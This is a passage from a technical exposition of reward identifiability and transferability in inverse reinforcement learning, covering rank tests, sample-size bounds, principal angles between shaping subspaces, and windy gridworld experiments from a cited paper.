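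At a high temperature of 10, the observer again needs about 2.2 million decisions, because the expert acts almost at random and its preferences shift its choices only slightly from even odds.

### Estimated transitions

When transitions are random, estimates of them make the exact rank test nearly useless. If an observer estimates two identical environments from separate samples, the estimates will differ slightly, and the matrix built from them will usually pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the difference. Let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated $M$. (The theorem calls it an eigenvalue, but $M$ is square only when there are exactly two actions.) By their Theorem 8, the true environments pass the rank test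 if

$$\sigma > \epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

This is because changing a matrix moves each singular value by at most the spectral norm of the change. $M$ has $2|A|$ blocks, and the errors change each block by at most $\epsilon$ times a discount factor, so $\sigma$ differs from its true value by at most the right side.

In the earlier pair of environments with a discount factor of 0.9, "switch" always succeeds in one and succeeds half the time in the other. For this pair, $\sigma$ is 0.042, so the test requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.023. If only the success rate of "switch" is uncertain, the observer has to know it to within about 0.012. This is much stricter than necessary for this example, because the pair passes for any success rate below 1.

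Rolland and colleagues also bound the number of samples. By their Theorem 9, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $N$ samples give an error of at most

$$\epsilon = |S|\sqrt{\frac{\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{2N}} + \frac{2(|S|+1)\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{3N}$$

for every action. Ignoring the second term, which is small when $N$ is large, and writing $\gamma$ for the larger discount factor, the two theorems together require

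$$N \approx \frac{\gamma^2|A||S|^2\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{\sigma^2}.$$

For the pair above and $\delta = 0.05$, $N$ is about 17,000. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples $N$. An observer who only watches also has to wait for the expert to take each action. If the expert chooses an action once in a thousand decisions, seeing it 17,000 times takes about 17 million decisions. This much data only establishes that the reward is identifiable, not how close the estimate will be.

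With many states, an observer may prefer not to estimate transition matrices, and instead put each recorded next state straight into the equations and choose the values that minimize the average squared mismatch. For a single expert, Kang points out that this introduces an error that more data doesn't remove. One recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expected future value, but squaring the mismatch adds the variance of that value.

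The variance is zero when the value function is constant, so the shortcut favors value functions that are too flat. For the same pair of environments, with exact policies and equal weight on every state and action, it gives value gaps of 0.04 and 0.005, while the true gaps are 1 and 1.82. Even with unlimited data, the observer's estimate ends up close to the rival reward. Averaging over the recorded next states for each state and action before squaring avoids the bias, but this means estimating the transition probabilities after all.

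### Angles instead of a yes or no

The rank test has the same weakness in the earlier example from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where two experts are almost optimal for the negative of their true reward. The paper replaces the test with a measure of how differently two environments respond to shaping.

In each environment, the shaping terms form an $|S|$-dimensional subspace of the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the constant rewards, and the rank test succeeds if they share nothing else. The paper compares the subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces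 contain the constant rewards. The second is zero exactly when the rank test fails, and if it is small, some non-constant shaping term in one environment is nearly a shaping term in the other.

The paper varies only the transition probabilities, but we can calculate the angle for two discount factors in the same way. These four pairs of experts in the two-state world all pass the rank test:

| Difference between the experts | Condition number | Second angle $\theta$ | $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$ |
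|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.9 and 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.4° | 56 |
| "Switch" succeeds always, or half the time | 51 | 2.7° | 1,800 |
| Discount factors 0.9 and 0.89 | 360 | 0.32° | 130,000 |
| "Switch" succeeds always, or 99% of the time | 4,000 | 0.03° | 16 million |

The last column appears in the paper's main guarantee, Theorem 3.10. Suppose the observer has found a reward for which both experts are nearly optimal, each losing at most $\hat\epsilon$ per step, counting entropy bonuses. Then a policy trained on that reward, in an environment with any transition probabilities, loses at most

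$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_R\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

per step under the true reward. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ depend on the type of entropy bonus and the size of the problem. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state at least some minimum share of the time, which holds if each run can start in any state.

The proof first shows that if an expert is nearly optimal for a reward, that reward is close to the true one plus a shaping term. If we draw each environment's shaping terms as a line through the true reward, the observer's reward must lie in a narrow strip around each of the two lines. The strips cross in a diamond with the true reward at its center. If each strip extends a distance $w$ to either side of its line, the far corners of the diamond are $w/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the center, where $\theta$ is the angle between the lines. When the lines are almost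 parallel, the diamond is very long, so the observer's reward can fit both experts and still be far from the true one. The loss grows with the square of this distance, which is why the formula contains a square.

The observer can compute the angles from estimated transitions. With two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the sine of an estimated angle is off by at most 9 times the combined spectral error of the two transition estimates. For the pair with an angle of 2.7°, this bound rules out an angle of zero only if the combined error is below about 0.005.

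For more than two experts, the paper bases its bound on the pair with the largest second angle, and says that this bound may be loose. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, three environments together identify the reward but every pair fails the rank test, so all the second angles are zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### One expert and a similar environment

A small angle makes a reward harder to identify but safer to reuse. Theorem 3.11 bounds the loss in a new environment from using a reward learned from a single expert. The bound depends on how nearly optimal the expert is for the learned reward and on the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. For example, an observer who learns the rival reward $\log\pi$ where "switch" always succeeds can safely use it where "switch" succeeds 99 percent of the time, because the expert acts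 almost the same in both environments.

Similar transition probabilities always give small angles, but very different ones can too. In the example with the negated reward, a bad next state is about three times as likely in one environment as in the other, but the shaping terms are almost the same in both.

### How large the guarantees are

The constants in Theorem 3.10 can be huge. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor

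$$|A|^{1/(1-\gamma)}\exp\!\left(\frac{2R}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Take two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Even with the most favorable angle and visit shares, the guaranteed loss is then more than $10^{16}$ times $\hat\epsilon$. A different bonus, the Tsallis entropy, lowers this to about $2\times10^{10}$, because under it the probability of a bad action falls only with the square of its disadvantage, not exponentially. Real losses are probably much smaller. The paper proves only sufficient conditions for the worst case, and it left open in 2024 whether the constants could be improved.

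The paper gives no comparable guarantee for optimal experts without an entropy bonus. Such a guarantee would probably be difficult to obtain, according to the paper, without further restrictions on the reward. Without the bonus, an expert can be nearly optimal for a reward that is not close to the true one, even up to shaping.

To find a reward for which all the experts are nearly optimal, the paper proposes an algorithm that starts from an arbitrary reward. In each round it computes a nearly optimal policy for the current reward in every environment and simulates it. It then raises the reward where the experts spend more time than these policies do and lowers it where they spend less. The final answer is the average of the rewards from all rounds. For $K$ experts, Theorem 4.1 guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that each expert is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal, provided that the observer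 has

$$\frac{128K\log(6|S||A|/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon^2}$$

runs of each expert and uses $256K^2/\hat\epsilon^2$ rounds. With two experts, two states, two actions, $\hat\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 158,000 runs of 55 steps from each expert. With 100 states and 4 actions it is 276,000 runs, so the number of states hardly matters at this stage.

The angle $\theta$ matters much more. The number of runs grows as $1/\hat\epsilon^2$, and Theorem 3.10 requires $\hat\epsilon$ to shrink in proportion to $\sin^2(\theta/2)$. Halving a small angle therefore multiplies the runs needed for the same guarantee by about 16.

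More data doesn't reduce the error that comes from experts not being quite soft-optimal. If an expert's total can differ from that of a truly soft-optimal expert by up to $\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ under some reward, the paper's guarantee holds with $\hat\epsilon + 2K\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ in place of $\hat\epsilon$. A small angle magnifies both terms.

### Two experts in the wind

The paper's 2024 experiments used a 6-by-6 grid with wind. The wind direction is fixed in each environment, whereas in the earlier windy gridworld it was part of the state. One expert moves in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and with probability $\beta$ the wind pushes the agent one square further. At $\beta = 0$ the two environments would be identical. The experiments used $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the second angle grew with $\beta$.

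They drew 10 random rewards, each with a value of 1 or −1 on 10 state-action pairs, and generated between 1,000 and a million runs of 100 steps from each expert, at a temperature of 0.3. They then trained policies on the learned rewards in two new environments, one with a south wind at full strength and one with no wind, where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before, for example down instead of right.

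Rewards learned from experts in stronger winds were closer to the true ones and led to smaller losses in both new environments. The difference was larger in the grid with the changed actions. With a weak wind, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as we would expect if many rewards fit both experts almost equally well.

More runs also brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones, but many were needed. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the algorithm matches the experts' recorded visits, including their random fluctuations. They suggest reducing the number of unknowns in the reward, for example by using known features.
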